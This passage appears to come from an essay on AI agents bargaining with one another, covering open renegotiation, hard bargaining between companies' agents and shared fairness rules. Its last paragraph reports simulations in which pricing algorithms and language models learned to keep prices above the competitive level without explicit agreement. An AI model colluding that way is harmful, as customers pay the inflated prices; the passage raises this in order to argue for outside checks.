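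The parties also learn things that a general norm can't cover in advance. If the customer starts doing part of the supplier's work, an equal split may no longer seem fair to either of them. An agent that can renegotiate openly will do better than one that insists on the original custom. It should tell the other side why it wants to change the terms, since an unexplained change looks like an attempt to take more.

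Companies are better able than most individuals to check a deal and find another partner, so there is less reason to object if their agents bargain hard over the price of office chairs. Two hard bargainers may reach no deal at all, but a company buying chairs can then try another supplier. In the standoffs that concern Torges, there may be no second attempt, so having common rules is worth giving up considerable bargaining advantage.

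Rules that make agents fair to each other can still harm other people. Baronchelli cites simulations in which pricing algorithms, and later language models, learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit agreement. If two sellers' agents did this and split the extra profit equally, they would satisfy almost any rule for fairness between the two sellers. Developers who write shared rules would therefore have to consider customers' interests too, and let someone outside the deal check the results.
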